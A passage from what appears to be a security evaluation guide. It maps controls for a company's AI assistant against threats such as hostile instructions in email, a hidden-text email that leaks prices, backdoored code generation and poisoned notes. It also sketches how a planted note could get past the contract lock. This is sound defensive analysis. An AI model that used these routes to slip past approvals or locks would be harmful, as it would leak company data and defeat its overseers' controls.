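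- **Image block:** the chat window loads images only from the company's own servers.
- **Contract lock:** the assistant can't open contracts in a session that includes outside email.
- **Approval:** an employee approves each email, and a programmer approves each code change.
- **File permissions:** the assistant opens only the files in the document store that the employee may open.
- **Package list:** the controlling program rejects code that installs a package from outside an approved list.
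- **Call limit:** emails from one sender can use only a small part of the daily budget for model calls.
- **Rotation:** an engineer replaces the assistant's credentials every 30 days.

In this invented matrix, "stops" means the control would be enough by itself if it worked as intended, and "reduces" means it would prevent only some cases or limit the harm. A dash means the team looked for a connection and found none.

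| Threat | Image block | Contract lock | Approval | File permissions | Package list | Call limit | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in an email | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | – | – | – | – |
| Hostile instruction in a document or code file | Reduces | – | Reduces | – | – | – | – |
| Malicious package in a code change | – | – | Reduces | – | Stops | – | – |
| Hidden flaw in the model that makes it write unsafe code | – | – | Reduces | – | – | – | – |
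| Harmful code that the assistant writes unprompted | – | – | Reduces | – | – | – | – |
| Email with the wrong customer's prices | – | – | Reduces | – | – | – | – |
| Old approval applied to a changed draft | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| False entry in the notes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Colleagues read contract details in the notes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Employee reaches files closed to her | – | – | – | Stops | – | – | – |
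| Long emails use up the budget | – | – | – | – | – | Stops | – |

Eight of the eleven threats have at least one control, so plain coverage is 73 per cent. Only three have a control that would stop the threat on its own.

**Three threats have no control.** The old approval is the most instructive, because the approval step itself fails in this scenario. A hurried reviewer might have seen that the assistant already has an approval step and written "reduces" there. The *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* draft contains a suitable remedy, which requires approvals to expire and to be cryptographically linked to the exact details of the action. If the text changes, the approval no longer matches and the program can't send the email.

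The other two threats without a control involve the notes. The file permissions apply to the document store, so they don't protect a summary the model has saved elsewhere. The company could let employees read only the notes from their own sessions. To deal with false entries, it could record the source of each note and delete notes that come from outside text.

The framework fails the last acceptance statement if it has classes for these serious threats but offers no control for them. If it lacks the classes, it fails the second-to-last statement, which requires a class for every serious threat the team derived.

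**Five threats have only one control each.** Approval is the only control for three of them: the hidden flaw, the harmful code and the wrong prices. It appears in six rows, so the plan relies heavily on people reading carefully even when they are tired. An employee who approves 50 emails a day may well stop checking the recipients. The team could add an automatic check that compares the customer named in a price file with the address on the email. A second control helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first, so a program is a better addition here than a second employee who approves the same drafts.

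A single control is sometimes enough. For example, a simple permission check that keeps an employee out of restricted files may need no backup if the company tests it often. The team should focus on serious threats whose only control reduces them without stopping them.

**Rotation answers no threat in the matrix.** It would help against an outsider who steals the assistant's credentials, but the team's list omits that threat because the company left ordinary break-ins to its existing security programme. Rotation probably belongs in that programme too. An empty column can mean that a control is unnecessary, that it belongs to another team, or that the threat list has a gap, and the evaluator has to find out which.

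### Mapped controls and effective controls

A mark in the matrix, like a filled cell in OWASP's crosswalk between risks and controls, shows that someone judged a control relevant, not that it works. For example, the AISVS draft requires each of an agent's tools to run in isolation with only the network access it needs. Even perfect isolation would not stop the white-letter email from leaking the prices, because the employee's own computer sends them out when the chat window loads the image. A reviewer might nevertheless map the control to this attack, since both involve data leaving the company, and the company could pass an audit of the control without being protected from the attack.

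In ordinary computer security, the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, has mapped its safeguards to the attack techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Version 2.0 of its *Community Defense Model* (2021) concluded from this mapping that the Center's most basic set of safeguards defends against 77 per cent of the techniques used in five common types of attack. This helps a small organisation decide what to do first, but the percentage is based on analysts matching safeguards to techniques, not on a count of attacks that failed.

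A simple model shows how much that difference can matter. Suppose an attack needs five techniques, chosen at random, and stopping any one of them stops the attack. If the safeguards always work, the attack succeeds only when all five techniques are among the uncovered 23 per cent, which happens about once in 1,550 attempts (0.23⁵). If the safeguards work only half the time, each technique has a 61.5 per cent chance of success, and the attack succeeds about once in 11 attempts (0.615⁵). The mapping puts coverage at 77 per cent in both cases. Real attackers choose techniques they expect to work, so the true success rate could be higher still.

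Labels on security products have a similar weakness. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud et al., USENIX Security 2024) studied ATT&CK-labeled detection rules from three commercial products and one public collection. It compared the labels on rules for 37 threats that at least two of the rule sets could detect. Products often gave the same threat different labels, and those that covered the same technique didn't consistently detect the same threats. Many techniques were unsuitable for detection rules, so no product could sensibly aim for complete coverage. A buyer comparing two AI monitoring products labeled "prompt injection" should ask which attacks each one detects.

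### Evidence that AI controls work

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well AI controls work comes mostly from laboratory tests. Developers and researchers run known attacks against a system with and without a defence, then compare the success rates. Such tests can show that a defence helps against those attacks. But researchers have often broken prompt injection defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks by designing new attacks for the specific defence. A result is therefore more convincing if the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to look for a way around it.

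Experiments can also show that a control that sounds sensible does little. Srinivasan and colleagues found this with peer review in teams of AI agents, and the UK AI Security Institute found it with telling a model that its target was a real person. A reviewer could easily have mapped either measure to the threat it was meant to address.

Evidence from ordinary use is much scarcer. Public incident reports seldom describe which controls the victim had in place, and companies whose controls worked have little reason to publish anything. Nobody can yet compare losses across many similar companies with and without a given AI control. The notes on the AISVS requirements in OWASP's wiki include open research questions and ratings of tool maturity, which give some idea of how unsettled the subject is.

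There is a stronger case for controls that limit what an assistant can do than for filters, because those controls don't depend on recognising the attack. The company can still test both. Suppose it tests a filter that looks for hidden instructions in email. The team writes 50 variants of the white-letter email, and 40 succeed without the filter but only 10 with it, so the success rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent. But an attacker can easily send more emails. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance, at least one of ten emails will succeed 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

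The contract lock is better against repeated attempts because the assistant can't open a contract no matter how many emails an attacker sends. The team should still try to get around it, for example with an email that gets the model to copy a hostile instruction into its notes. If the next session includes no outside email, the lock would be off when the model reads that instruction. Because no control covers false entries in the notes, the attack would then get past the contract lock as well.
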